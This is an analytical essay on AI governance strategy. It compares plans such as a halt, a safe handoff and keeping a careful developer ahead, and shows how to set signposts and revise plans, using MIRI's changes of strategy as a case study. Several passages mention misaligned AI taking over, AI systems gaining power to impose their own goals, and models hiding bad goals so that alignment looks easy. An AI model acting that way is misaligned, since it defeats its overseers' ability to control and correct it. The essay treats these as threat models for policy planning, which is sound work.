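*Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), looks for robust actions by comparing nine strategic visions. These are high-level views of how the world could safely get through the arrival of powerful AI. Delaney and colleagues consider three dangers: misaligned AI taking over, competition over AI leading to war, and a small group using AI to concentrate power.

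BlueDot's *Visions of Victory*, part of an AI safety course, explains that the nine visions lie along two axes, from private to government control and from centralised to distributed development. A single national project would be centralised and government-controlled, while several competing companies with little regulation would be distributed and private. IAPS rates each vision on feasibility and on each of the three dangers.

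Improving developers' cybersecurity is desirable under almost all of the visions. The value of a larger American lead over China, by contrast, depends on whether a vision seeks an international balance of power. Applying the same exercise to the three families of plans gives roughly this result:

| Present action | Plan for a halt | Plan for a safe handoff | Plan to keep a careful developer ahead |
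|---|---|---|---|
| Improve developers' cybersecurity | Helps, because thieves could keep training a stolen model in secret | Helps, because thieves could skip the safety checks | Helps, because theft could end the lead |
| Develop better tests of whether an AI is trustworthy | Helps governments judge when to end the halt | Essential | Helps the developer see when to slow down |
| Track advanced chips | Essential | Helps if it makes a slowdown enforceable | Helps to enforce export controls |
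| Increase the American lead over China | Probably hurts, because China may fear a treaty that freezes its disadvantage | Helps only if the developer spends the lead on checks | Essential for the national version |

Even cybersecurity improvements could backfire under the deterrence plan of Hendrycks and his co-authors, which relies on rivals being able to attack one another's AI projects. If developers became secure enough to keep out the best state hackers, a frightened rival would lose its mildest form of sabotage and might turn to bombs. This risk is real but distant, because no developer is close to that level of security. Meanwhile, better protection against ordinary criminals and weaker states has almost no downside under any plan.

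IAPS presents its ratings as subjective and shows them as colours, with red for high risk or low feasibility, green for the opposite, and yellow in between. The ratings help planners spot large differences but can't support a fine-grained ranking. Counting the visions under which an action helps can also mislead, because the nine are not equally likely to succeed. If an action gains 2 under eight visions and loses 2 under the ninth, and the ninth has a 60% chance of being the one that matters, the action's expected value is −0.4, even though it helps under eight of the nine. Planners should weight the visions before counting them, even if the weights are rough.

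An action that works under several plans can still depend on a single fact about the world. Chip tracking does well in the table, but it would lose value in all three columns if dangerous AI needed few chips. The planner therefore has to test the action against different futures as well as different plans. CFG, a European think tank, did this with 20 policy options that it judged to perform well in all five of its AI scenarios. It also assessed how urgent each option was, how hard it would be for governments to carry out, and whether it was politically realistic.

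CFG used the same scenarios to find the options and to test them, which makes the options look somewhat more robust than they are. A fairer test would use scenarios that someone else wrote. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) describes a suitable set published by Britain's Government Office for Science. An option that did well in both CFG's five scenarios and the British five would deserve more trust.

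### When robust actions are too weak

The main argument against robust actions is that they may be too weak to achieve any victory. Excellent security would keep dangerous AI away from thieves, but it wouldn't make the AI trustworthy or persuade a government to stop its development. If every organisation chose actions that almost nobody could object to, they might all do useful work and still not achieve victory.

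This problem doesn't appear in the two-action example because every unit of value there is worth having. Suppose instead that preventing a catastrophe takes 8 units and that anything less achieves nothing. Action B then can't succeed alone, while A succeeds whenever its assumptions hold. With 30% confidence in those assumptions, A has a 30% chance of victory and B has none, even though B had the higher expected value in the original example.

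Robust actions might still succeed in combination. Four organisations that each chose B would produce 12 units if the assumptions held and 10 if they didn't, which is enough either way. But this works only if their effects add up. Better security, better tests of AI systems and better inspection methods might well add up, since each deals with a different weakness, but four campaigns for the same security standard would not. If the assumptions failed, a fifth organisation that chose A would contribute −4 and pull the total down from 10 to 6, which is not enough for the combined effort to succeed.

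When no theory of victory is clearly best, Convergence Analysis sensibly prefers actions that support several of them, such as raising public awareness of AI risk and strengthening AI governance organisations. If few such actions exist, it would rather go "all in" on one theory or a small group of compatible ones. Raising public awareness may be less robust than it looks, though, because a public that learns how powerful AI could become might demand a halt but might also demand that its own country build it first.

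Other writers put more weight on keeping options open. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* argues that uncertainty about AI makes winner-take-all strategies exceptionally risky, since no competitor can confidently predict how fast AI will advance or what weapons its rivals will develop. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney wants institutions that can learn as events unfold and keep mistakes fixable. Watney thinks many disagreements about AI policy are really about which future is coming, so policymakers can respond to them by hedging, but disagreements about values have to go through democratic politics.

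Hedging works as long as the important choices can wait. An institution that keeps its options open must eventually use one of them, and some options expire, as Russell's did when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949. A treaty on training runs may also need years of specialised preparation before anyone knows whether governments will sign it. If every group waited to find out, governments that later wanted a treaty would not have that option.

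The right balance therefore depends on what other organisations are doing. A funder that supports 20 groups can pay for a few specialised bets, provided that they would be useless rather than harmful if they failed and that the other groups don't depend on the same assumption. A single group can also specialise if others are already doing the robust work well. It should be much more reluctant when a failed bet would do harm, because other people would suffer from its mistake.

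## Setting signposts and revising the plan

If a group's specialised bet fails, the group needs to find out while it still has money and time to do something else. A signpost can give that warning if people can observe it clearly, it appears early enough to act on, and the group has already decided how to respond.

### Choosing a signpost

Clear signs are hard to find. In one Army exercise, Dewar and his colleagues asked what would show that the United Nations was replacing the United States as the world's policeman. A UN intervention in a conflict would be genuine evidence, since nobody had a reason to fake it. But even seven interventions in a row might not settle the question, so planners have to judge what mix of cases, for and against, would count as a clear sign. A group whose plan needs governments to want a halt has the same problem interpreting speeches by worried politicians. It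 could decide to count only bills that limit training and reach a vote in a national legislature.

Signposts also have to be hard to fake. A developer that wants to avoid regulation may understate what its models can do, so a test by an outside evaluator is a better signpost than the developer's own announcement.

The oil company Shell once found a signpost that gave years of warning. It was considering a very expensive platform to extract gas from the Troll field in the North Atlantic, which would pay off only if gas prices stayed high. European countries had informally agreed to buy no more than 35% of their gas from the Soviet Union, and prices could collapse if they dropped that limit. Shell's planners thought the countries would drop it only after major reform in Moscow, so they listed the politicians and economists who might lead that reform. The list included Mikhail Gorbachev and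 the economist Abel Aganbegyan, whom Gorbachev brought to Moscow as his chief economic adviser in 1985.

Dewar takes this story from a book by Peter Schwartz, and it is probably tidier than what happened. Nobody reports how many other names and events Shell watched that came to nothing. But the planners' method is sound. They asked what would have to happen before the assumption failed, and watched for that.

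The decision tied to a signpost matters as much as the sign itself. "Reconsider our strategy" is a weak response because a group can reconsider and then carry on as before. "Stop hiring for this programme and move half its budget" is much better because anyone can check whether the group did it.

### Protecting an assumption and preparing for its failure

A group can act before an assumption fails. Dewar separates shaping actions, which try to keep an assumption true, from hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. Someone planning a picnic can't prevent rain, but can hedge by clearing a space indoors and putting the barbecue under the eaves. They can wait until it rains to carry the table inside.

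To protect its income from a fall in oil prices, Shell began research on a cleaner gasoline that it could sell for more. To prepare for such a fall, it cut the cost of the Troll project and refused to buy other oil companies at the high prices of the late 1970s. When the price of oil collapsed, Shell could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

A group working on chip tracking could take a protective action, such as persuading developers not to publish methods that make training cheaper. It could also take a preparatory one, such as teaching some of its inspectors to audit research teams, which they could still do if chip counting stopped working.

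Any of these actions can wait if a signpost will give the group enough warning to complete it. If there will be no warning, an action can wait only if the group could complete it quickly after the assumption failed. For example, if a signpost gives a year's notice, the group can wait to retrain an inspector, which takes a year, but not to negotiate an agreement with a foreign regulator, which takes three.

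Preparing for a plan to fail can also cause it to fail. In Dewar's example, someone who meets a wild animal should stand still and look fierce, because backing away to get a head start may provoke an attack. Similarly, a government negotiating a halt would give its rival a good reason to walk out if it built a secret data centre in case the talks failed, but not if it trained inspectors.

A plan with ten vulnerable assumptions has 1,023 possible combinations of failures, so the RAND team advises planners to prepare for one failure at a time, except where a combination clearly matters. That exception applies fairly often to AI plans, because several of their assumptions depend on whether governments take the danger seriously. Planners should prepare for those assumptions to fail together.

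### One signpost worked out in full

A plan might assume that training a dangerous model takes more chips than a government can hide. Scher and colleagues were unsure whether inspectors could find a site with 1,000 H100s, which by their figures for chip speed can perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. If training a dangerous model takes no more than that, the assumption has failed.

The signpost has to appear well before that point. Suppose the group needs 12 months to change its work and reviews the evidence every three months, so that it might notice a change up to three months late. It therefore needs 15 months of warning. If training efficiency improves *r*-fold a year, the threshold should be:

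threshold = failure level × *r*^(years of warning needed)

The sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated gives 3 × 10²⁵ × 6^1.25, or about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The threefold rate in MIRI's draft agreement gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A group that used the slower rate when the faster one was correct would have about six months to respond instead of 12.

| Part of the signpost | What the group writes down |
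|---|---|
| Assumption | A model that passes a fixed set of hacking and research tests takes more training than 1,000 hidden H100s can do in a year |
| Measurement | The lowest credible estimate of the computing power used to train any model that passes |
| Threshold | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP or less |
| Person responsible | The research director makes the estimate, and a board member from outside the chip programme rules on it |
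| Review | March 1, 2027, and every three months after that |
| Response | Stop hiring for chip tracking at once, warn partner governments within a month, and move half the staff to auditing research teams within a year |

The board member is there because the research director's job may depend on the answer. The tests must also stay the same across reviews, or the group could avoid the threshold by making them harder.

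If such a model needs 10²⁷ FLOP today, sixfold progress would bring the group to its threshold in about eight months. But Kaplan reported that public estimates of training compute have usually been too high. If the estimates were three times too high, the group would notice the crossing about seven months late, more than half the time it needs. It should therefore add a second sign that doesn't rely on those estimates, such as an organisation with fewer than 10,000 H100s training a model that passes. 10,000 H100s can perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year.

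The group's response to a signpost should depend on how often it gives false alarms. Suppose the assumption has a 20% chance of failing during the period, and the signpost would catch 90% of failures. If it also gives a false alarm in 10% of the cases where the assumption holds, then after an alarm the assumption has a 31% chance of still holding. In the earlier comparison, training treaty inspectors was better than improving developers' security only if that chance was above about 48%, so the group should switch to security. If false alarms occur in 30% of the cases where the assumption holds, the chance is 57%, and the group should keep its inspectors but start on the cheaper preparations.

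### How quickly assumptions move

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had been more bullish than most, but he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, would be 32% by the end of the year, and it was 94% by September.

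Forecasts can also swing back and forth. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding early in 2027 and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. In December 2025, the project released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model, largely because the project now expected AI to speed up research less before then. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their own estimates about a year and a half earlier. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI, which suggests that the December model's estimate of AI's contribution was too low.

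Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, and the project published its revisions. But these swings make a forecast date a poor signpost. A plan to change course in 2029, when AI is expected to automate coding, will fail if AI gets there in 2027. Tying the change to AI completing a specific set of research tasks would still work in that case, as long as somebody keeps checking.

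Checks also need to be frequent. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold between annual reviews, but only 1.8-fold between quarterly ones.

### MIRI's changes of plan

MIRI has changed its plan more openly than most organisations, and over a longer period.

| Change | Assumption that failed | Time it took | What MIRI kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2003: from speeding up AI to making it friendly | Greater intelligence brings greater morality | About three years | The aim of building the AI |
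| By December 2017: from a friendly AI to a limited one that ends the period of acute danger | Probably that people could settle the long-run future in one step | Up to four and a half years after mid-2013 | The belief that aligned AI was the likeliest way out |
| December 2020: away from the 2017 research programme | New foundations for AI would be ready in time | Three years and eight months | Older theoretical research, and doubts about other groups' methods |
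| 2023: to an international halt | Alignment research could arrive in time, and governments would not listen | About three more years | The view that the acute danger must end first |

Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. After studying the problem, he concluded that such an AI would not automatically be good. The aim became a "Friendly AI", one that would reliably act in humanity's interest, and Yudkowsky expected MIRI or a close equivalent to build it. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, was less sure. In MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), he describes a compromise over its mission statement. The new version said MIRI existed to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact". This still allowed MIRI to build such a system if necessary.

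By the end of 2017, the picture was different. MIRI (2017) used backward chaining to get from the outcome it wanted to something people could do today. The chain used the term AGI, or artificial general intelligence, for AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. Read backward, it ran:

1. In the end state, humanity works out what a good long-run future is and brings it about.
2. Before that, people need a stable period in which to learn enough to choose well.
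3. Before that, the period of acute danger from AGI must end.
4. To end it, somebody needs a sufficiently powerful technology.
5. The likeliest way to develop that technology in time is to use AGI systems limited to particular tasks.
6. So a project must build an aligned AGI with only the abilities this job requires.
7. That project needs a lead over its rivals and a thorough understanding of its own system.
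8. So researchers must steer the field toward kinds of AI that people can understand and align.

MIRI worked on the last of these. It did not believe that any existing project was careful enough to build the limited AGI.

MIRI preferred a limited AI because it thought that anyone who rushed to fix the long-run future would make catastrophic mistakes, and that each added ability would make a system harder to align. But it never explained when or why it had given up its earlier, more ambitious aim, as a reader complained in the discussion below *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*. The reader had already asked when MIRI would publish more about its strategy, and a staff member had replied that some topics were sensitive and that the organisation had repeatedly failed to word its thoughts in a way it was comfortable publishing. That may be a fair reason for silence, but outsiders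 still can't tell which evidence changed MIRI's mind.

### The research programme of 2017

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (April 2017) announced a new line of exploratory research. Senior staff had come to think AGI might arrive sooner than they had expected, partly because AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players without any major conceptual advance. They kept the new work private in case it sped up AGI, and planned to reassess it that autumn.

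The most ambitious part of the research was to find a replacement for gradient descent, the method developers use to train nearly all modern AI by repeatedly making small adjustments to a model to reduce its errors. The researchers wanted a method that would work as broadly but produce systems people could understand from the start. According to MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), nobody involved expected the research "to die soon", and most results would stay inside the organisation by default.

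In May 2019, MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) called progress on the new work "steady and significant", though considerably slower than the staff wanted. That December, MIRI (2019) reported that the year's progress had been slower than expected. Nate Soares, its executive director, was disappointed but expected exciting results "reasonably soon", and MIRI planned to hire about ten more research staff by the end of 2021. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project, which was moving too slowly for a field with a deadline, had "largely failed". He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory.

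After the change, some staff left, some tried to rescue parts of the research, and others moved to new experiments. MIRI's annual spending had grown from about $1.9 million in 2017 to just over $7.4 million in 2020, partly because of the pandemic, so admitting failure can't have been easy.

MIRI did have something close to a set of signposts, but it didn't cover this programme. Each year from 2015 to 2018, MIRI predicted its progress in several research areas on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), then scored the results. For 2018, it fell short in three of five areas and matched its predictions in the other two. But the predictions left out research that MIRI did not expect to publish soon, and MIRI warned that the scores were not a good measure of its overall progress. It made no new predictions for 2019 because it could not tell how much of its work it would publish, so the predictions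 stopped while MIRI was expanding the programme where they would have been most useful.

A private scorecard would have avoided that problem. In December 2019, for example, Soares could have written down one result he expected by June 2020 and named a colleague outside the programme to judge whether it had arrived. If it hadn't, MIRI might have changed course six months earlier. One objection is that a missed date would have been weak evidence because, as MIRI pointed out, basic research often goes years without a major result. But MIRI gave up partly because of the pace, so it must have had some idea of how slow was too slow, and it could have written that down in 2017.

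### The argument over one decisive act

MIRI dropped the research programme in 2020 but kept the idea that an aligned AI might have to end the danger. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky still measured success in alignment by whether a powerful AGI could carry out some "pivotal" feat of engineering without killing nearly everyone. A pivotal act decisively improves humanity's chances, for example by preventing anyone else from building a dangerous AI.

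In *Pivotal Act Intentions* (2022), the researcher Andrew Critch objected to planning around pivotal acts. He knew people who argued that the best or only way to reduce existential risk was for one team with a safe AGI to forcibly, though perhaps nonviolently, shut down every other AGI project. He thought their arguments were flawed and that the conclusion harmed institutions that adopted it.

If a developer is known to be planning to shut down its competitors, they have less reason to share safety research with it and more reason to race. Governments would have grounds to treat it as a threat. If the developer then failed to build a safe AGI, it would have damaged the cooperation that other plans need.

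*Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains that MIRI's 2017 list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see in a world where things went well. It was not a plan for MIRI to build AGI, and the project it mentioned could be anything from a small company to a multinational collaboration. Yudkowsky also argued that once one group can build AGI, many others will soon be able to. If some of them would destroy the world within months or a couple of years, somebody has to stop them, and he knew of no way to do that without AGI.

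That argument supports stopping dangerous projects, but not having one team do it alone. Governments could also stop them by agreement, if they were willing. In 2022 MIRI thought such an agreement much less likely than an alignment breakthrough. Critch's criticism therefore concerns a political assumption as well as a technological one, and MIRI changed its mind about the politics the following year.

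A plan that depends on one decisive act is also hard to correct, because most of the evidence about whether it works comes at the end, when the AI either performs the act safely or doesn't. A slower plan with several agreements along the way gives people more chances to notice a mistake.

### The turn to a halt

In January 2024, MIRI said that policy and communications would now probably take priority over research. It had less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the launches of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had made some of its staff think that AGI might need few further advances. The public and policymakers had also been more receptive than MIRI expected. At a US Senate forum in 2023, for example, the majority leader opened by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was.

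MIRI kept the first three links of its 2017 chain. It still thought that the acute danger had to end before humanity could safely choose its future, but it now wanted to end that danger through a halt. The rest of the chain changed, including the skills MIRI needed. One researcher dissented in a footnote to the announcement, arguing that research was still MIRI's greatest advantage and that it should do more technical work to support regulation. The objection was reasonable, since MIRI had spent years hiring mathematicians and programmers.

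The change came roughly three years after Soares admitted that the research programme had failed. MIRI spent much of that time looking for better plans and explaining its views to other researchers. A group that had prepared for failure in 2017, for instance by keeping two people working on policy, might have made the change sooner. But governments were less interested in 2021, so some of that work would have had little effect.

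### Learning from failure or rescuing the plan

A group can say it has learned something after any revision to its plan. Outsiders can check this by asking whether they could have predicted the change from the group's stated signposts. They could not have predicted the end of MIRI's research programme this way, because MIRI had never published a date or result that would make it stop, and a year earlier it had been planning to expand.

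They can also ask whether the group changed what it is doing now. MIRI does very well on this test, since it moved people and money in 2020 and again after 2023. A group that announces a new theory of victory but keeps the same staff on the same projects has probably changed only how it describes them. The direction of the change matters too, since Anthropic's February 2026 revision loosened its obligations.

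The hardest test of a plan is whether any result could have counted against it. MIRI's public predictions pass this test because they could be wrong and sometimes were. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) merged several research areas into one, and MIRI acknowledged that this might make it seem more accurate than it was. In 2016, progress had been much better than predicted in one of those areas and worse in two others, and the merger made these errors partly cancel out. MIRI therefore published the scores under the old headings as well. Any group that redefines its measures should do the same.

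The private programme does less well. Slow progress in 2018 and 2019 led MIRI to hire more people, and slow progress in 2020 led it to stop. Both decisions may have been right, because the same pace becomes more worrying as a deadline approaches, but MIRI didn't say beforehand when slow progress would be a reason to stop. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one employee, giving a personal view, called an ambitious research push, dated there to 2020 and 2021, "absolutely the right bet" even though it produced essentially nothing. A failed bet can still have been right, but to show that this one was, the employee would need to say what MIRI knew at the start and what odds that justified.

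MIRI's current plan is difficult to test for a different reason. In January 2024, MIRI called its policy efforts very unlikely to succeed, but considered every other plan it knew of even less likely to. Because it already expected to fail, a failed bill or a stalled treaty gives it little reason to change course. A group in this position needs signposts that would show when an alternative has become more promising. It could name the alignment result that would make research a better option than policy again, and ask somebody to check for it every six months.

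### Revising too often

A group can also respond to so many signs that it finishes nothing. Suppose a project takes two years and the group reviews it every three months. If each review has a 10% chance of a false alarm, and the group abandons the project at the first one, it has only a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of completing a good project.

Waiting for two alarms in a row raises that chance to about 94% if the errors are independent. They often won't be, because one bad estimate can affect several reviews. The second alarm should therefore come from a different measurement if possible. Waiting also delays the response by three months. In the chip example, the group could make up for this by raising its threshold from 3 × 10²⁶ to about 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the first alarm comes three months earlier.

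A group that had written a new plan for each of the AI Futures Project's forecasts would have started three plans in about a year. It could have avoided most of this replanning by asking which dates would change its actions. Suppose a group starts a two-year project in 2026 that will be useless once AI automates coding. If the forecast for automated coding moves from 2032 to 2030, that matters little because the project would still finish in 2028, but a move from 2030 to 2027 would matter.

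Basic research needs more patience, because a programme that will succeed and one that will fail can look alike for years. A group can agree at the start on a minimum period, say two years, during which slow progress alone won't end the work. It should also agree on the few events that would end the work early, such as a proof that the approach can't work or strong evidence that the deadline now falls within those two years. After that period, the researchers should have to justify continuing to someone willing to stop them.

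## When to plan backward and when not to

A group that has to rewrite its plan at every review may have the wrong kind of plan. Backward chaining needs a recognisable end state and a manageable number of routes to it, and many AI problems have neither. Planners can choose what to do in several other ways.

### Building general advantage

The simplest alternative is forward planning. The planner collects resources that would help in most futures and picks a specific goal only when the future is clearer. Chess players do this in the opening, and writers on rationality forums recommend it for any goal that is distant or highly uncertain. For an AI safety group, the resources might be money, skilled staff, a reputation for accuracy and contacts in several governments.

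This works well when people know from experience what counts as an advantage. Chess players can learn this because the rules define winning, a game lasts a few hours, and ratings show whose ideas work. People planning AI safety strategy have no comparable way to learn what counts as an advantage.

Even in chess, players who have studied endings judge advantage better. By the usual count, a king and two knights are six points ahead of a lone king, but they can't force checkmate. A king and one pawn are only one point ahead and often win, because the pawn can become a queen. A player who had never studied endings might trade into the ending with two knights, expecting to win.

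Advantage is also easy to misjudge in war. North Vietnam's Tet Offensive of 1968 was a military defeat, but it turned many Americans against the war. An analyst judging by troops and territory would have called it a mistake. If American planners had asked how they might lose and worked backward from there, they might have seen that public support at home was one of their few weak points.

People's intuitions about what gives an advantage are probably least reliable for new technology, because nobody has seen how it turns out. For example, training talented young researchers looks helpful under almost any plan, but some of them will go on to make AI more capable. How much that matters depends on what happens later, so a group that plans forward still needs someone to think about possible outcomes.

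A planner can combine the two methods by planning more distant goals in less detail. A software company that hopes to be sold might work back from the sale to its next release, then to a bug, and finally to a few lines of code. It wouldn't plan next year's release in the same detail.

### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should now build up their ability to regulate AI but avoid heavy rules until they know more. (This is Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, not the Bullock who wrote with Katzke.) They assume that transformative AI may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what form it will take, that its military uses will force some government oversight, and that capable institutions take years to build.

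Winter and Bullock therefore look for measures that give governments more information or skill with almost no harm to innovation. These include reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, government testing of models, better security at developers, and hiring more experts than governments currently need. The burden can be very light. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule under which about five companies would each have emailed the government every few months. The word "radical" refers to the budget, because Winter and Bullock would pay for a useful measure even if there were a 95% chance of wasting the money.

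They also want rules that officials can change quickly. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the legislature passing it, DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying R1, its state-of-the-art reasoning model. If the governor had signed the bill, lawmakers would have had to pass another to cover such models. An agency could have updated the definition much faster.

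This approach works best when institutions take a long time to build and cost little to maintain. Its main weakness is that somebody must still decide when to use those institutions. Winter and Bullock accept that people may disagree about when regulation has become necessary. They say preparation may no longer be enough once transformative AI is imminent and dire risks are appearing, but they don't say who should judge this or on what evidence. One official could argue that the moment came in July, with the break-in at Hugging Face, while another could argue that it is years away. A reader of Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the argument, called deciding when to act the harder problem.

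Winter and Bullock recommend conditional rules for developers, and a legislature could use one here. It could pass a strict testing law now, to take effect when an outside evaluator confirms that a model has an ability named in the law. Anthropic's trouble with ambiguous thresholds suggests that the law should name an ability that tests can measure clearly.

Another reader of Bullock's article argued that political control makes it hard for agencies to build expert staff, citing a Supreme Court ruling of June 29, 2026, that ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence. A government could fund an excellent agency and then lose its experts after an election.

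Delay also preserves some options better than others. A government that waits until 2029 can still decide to test models or license developers. But as algorithms improve, counting chips will become a much less effective way to stop AI development. This doesn't trouble Winter and Bullock, who consider a treaty against frontier AI bad policy, but planners who want that option have to act sooner.

### Agreeing on a direction

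Groups that disagree about the best future may still agree on which way to move. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change people's priorities, whatever those priorities are now. They call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point. Each point is a political position, and its arrow shows which way someone who holds that position should move.

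Suppose a person currently gives an objective a weight of *X*. In the special circumstances *Y* that superintelligence would bring, they should give it a weight of *f*_Y(*X*). For instance, one party might give international coordination a weight of 2 out of 10 and another might give it 7. If coordination failures become more dangerous by both parties' standards, *f*_Y might add 2 to each weight, making them 4 and 9. The parties would still disagree, but both would want more coordination.

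The method fails if *f* has no pattern. If each party should change its priorities in its own way, Bostrom and colleagues say *f* is just a "lookup table", and analysts have to work through the parties one at a time.

They argue that, by most people's standards, superintelligence would make it more important to do safety research, share the benefits with everyone exposed to the risk, prevent the mistreatment of digital minds that can suffer, and have decision-makers who understand the technology. A coalition could work on any of these without agreeing on whether the world should end up with one AI project or many.

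Directions can conflict, though. Bostrom and colleagues want AI progress to be both fast and safe. They want to avoid unnecessary concentration of power, but they also want somebody to be able to impose global surveillance if nothing else would prevent a catastrophe. A government that knows these directions still has to decide how far to go in each, and Bostrom and colleagues leave concrete proposals to later work.

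A series of improvements can also lead to the wrong outcome. A hiker in fog who always walks uphill will reach the top of the nearest hill, but a valley may separate it from the highest one. In AI policy, each improvement to voluntary testing might make models a little safer while persuading legislators that they don't need a law.

### Blocking the paths to disaster

A planner can also start from the outcome they want to avoid. They write a specific story of how the disaster happens, then look for the step that is easiest to prevent.

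Suppose a bomb is about to explode in a crowded room. Someone planning backward from safety might decide to defuse it, realise they don't know how, and conclude that they should take a class in bomb disposal. Asking how the bomb would hurt people is more useful. Its fragments would hit anyone nearby with nothing in the way, so the planner can move people away or put up a barrier.

A forum post that applies this to AI begins with a four-step story in which developers build AI systems as capable as people, the systems pursue large-scale goals of their own, those goals conflict with human ones, and the systems gain enough power to impose them. The post describes preventing the first step, which a halt targets, as extremely unlikely, and the second and third as the most promising steps to work on. It breaks those two down into six research questions, such as how to stop an AI's goals from growing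 in scope. A researcher can start on any of these without knowing what a good future would look like.

Blocking one path to disaster helps less when there are many paths. Suppose the total risk of disaster is 65%. If it all comes from one path, blocking that path removes the risk. If it comes from ten independent paths with a 10% risk each, blocking one only lowers the total to 61% (1 − 0.9⁹). This method therefore suits people who think AI will probably be safe unless something specific goes wrong. It is less useful to someone who expects disaster by default, because blocking one path would leave most of the risk in place.

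The story may also be wrong. A team might spend years preventing AI systems from rewriting their own code, only to find that the danger came from somewhere else.

Convergence Analysis suggests that a theory of victory may be more useful than a list of threats because it is easier to design a strategy to reach one outcome than to avoid many. That seems right when the list is long or incomplete, but it is wrong for the bomb, where the danger is specific and many outcomes are safe. Stopping terrorists from using AI to make a particular kind of weapon is more like the bomb, while keeping superintelligence safe for good is more like the thousand-line program.

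### Aiming for a waystation

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes viatopia as a goal, defining it as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". Similarly, people lost in the wilderness can climb to higher ground and look around even if they don't know the way home.

MacAskill is trying to avoid two mistakes. One is designing an ideal society, which usually produces something that later generations find horrifying. The other is solving only the most urgent problem, which leaves planners with no way to set priorities when many huge problems arrive at once, as he expects during the transition to superintelligence.

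People plan for a viatopia by asking what would help a society no matter what it later aims for, then working back from a state that has those things. MacAskill's provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help society choose well, such as keeping many futures possible and letting better arguments win over time.

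This is still backward planning, but the chain is shorter and requires less agreement on values. The stable period in MIRI's 2017 plan was a similar middle step. The approach makes the most sense for people who can describe safe conditions for making a decision but don't know what the decision should be.

The idea is too vague to settle the hardest choices, though. MacAskill asks whether to speed up AI to cure disease or slow down to gain wisdom and security. Abundance favours speeding up and a low risk of catastrophe favours slowing down, so a planner needs to know how much of each a viatopia requires. People who like the idea may also disagree about what qualifies as a viatopia. In a forum discussion, one reader suggested competitive markets with good taxes and antitrust rules. Another replied that even a perfectly efficient market could make one person rich and leave eight billion in misery,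 so the outcome would depend largely on redistribution.

A viatopia might also be as hard to reach as a final end state, because it requires a very low risk of catastrophe, which is most of what the halt and handoff plans are meant to achieve. Planners who aim for a viatopia still have to make AI safe, even though they don't have to design the perfect society.

### Plans with branches

Some AI governance researchers have come close to writing out the set of conditionals that Katzke and Bullock wanted, by comparing three strategies across different timelines and levels of alignment difficulty:

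- **Cooperative development.** Laws and agreements help careful developers stay ahead, and society adopts their AI for defense before dangerous systems spread.
- **Strategic advantage.** The United States or a group of allies takes control of AI development and tries to build aligned AI first.
- **A halt.** It would last until governments had good safeguards.

These were roughly their preferences:

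| Difficulty of alignment | Under 5 years to transformative AI | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: current methods are enough | Strategic advantage, or a halt if time is extremely short | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate: experimental methods are enough | Strategic advantage or a halt | Cooperative development with stricter oversight, or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
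| Very hard: people need new methods, or none exist | A halt | A halt, at least below about ten years | Cooperative development |

If nobody can control the AI, it doesn't matter who builds it first, so they prefer a halt. With more than 20 years, researchers might find new methods and governments might learn to cooperate, so they prefer cooperative development even if alignment is very hard.

The table leaves out how likely governments are to adopt each strategy. It compares the three as if all were feasible and a planner started out indifferent between them. According to the paper, cooperative development would be the easiest to enact and a halt the hardest. The paper also warns that a failed halt could be worse than no attempt, because it might slow only the most careful developers.

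A planner also has to know which row and column they are in. The column, timeline length, is becoming clearer. The researchers gave 2027 as an example of an extremely short timeline, and in June 2026 Amodei thought powerful AI could be a year or two away. The row, alignment difficulty, is harder to determine because a model that hides bad goals can make alignment look easy.

The value of finding out how hard alignment is depends on whether the planner can still change course. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or very hard. Suppose also that racing for strategic advantage succeeds 60% of the time if alignment is easy and 5% if it is very hard, while a halt succeeds 30% of the time either way.

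| What the government does | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Halts without knowing the difficulty | 30% |
| Races without knowing the difficulty | 32.5% |
| Races, then tries to switch to a halt if alignment proves very hard | 35% |
| Cooperates, then switches to whichever strategy suits the difficulty | 39% |
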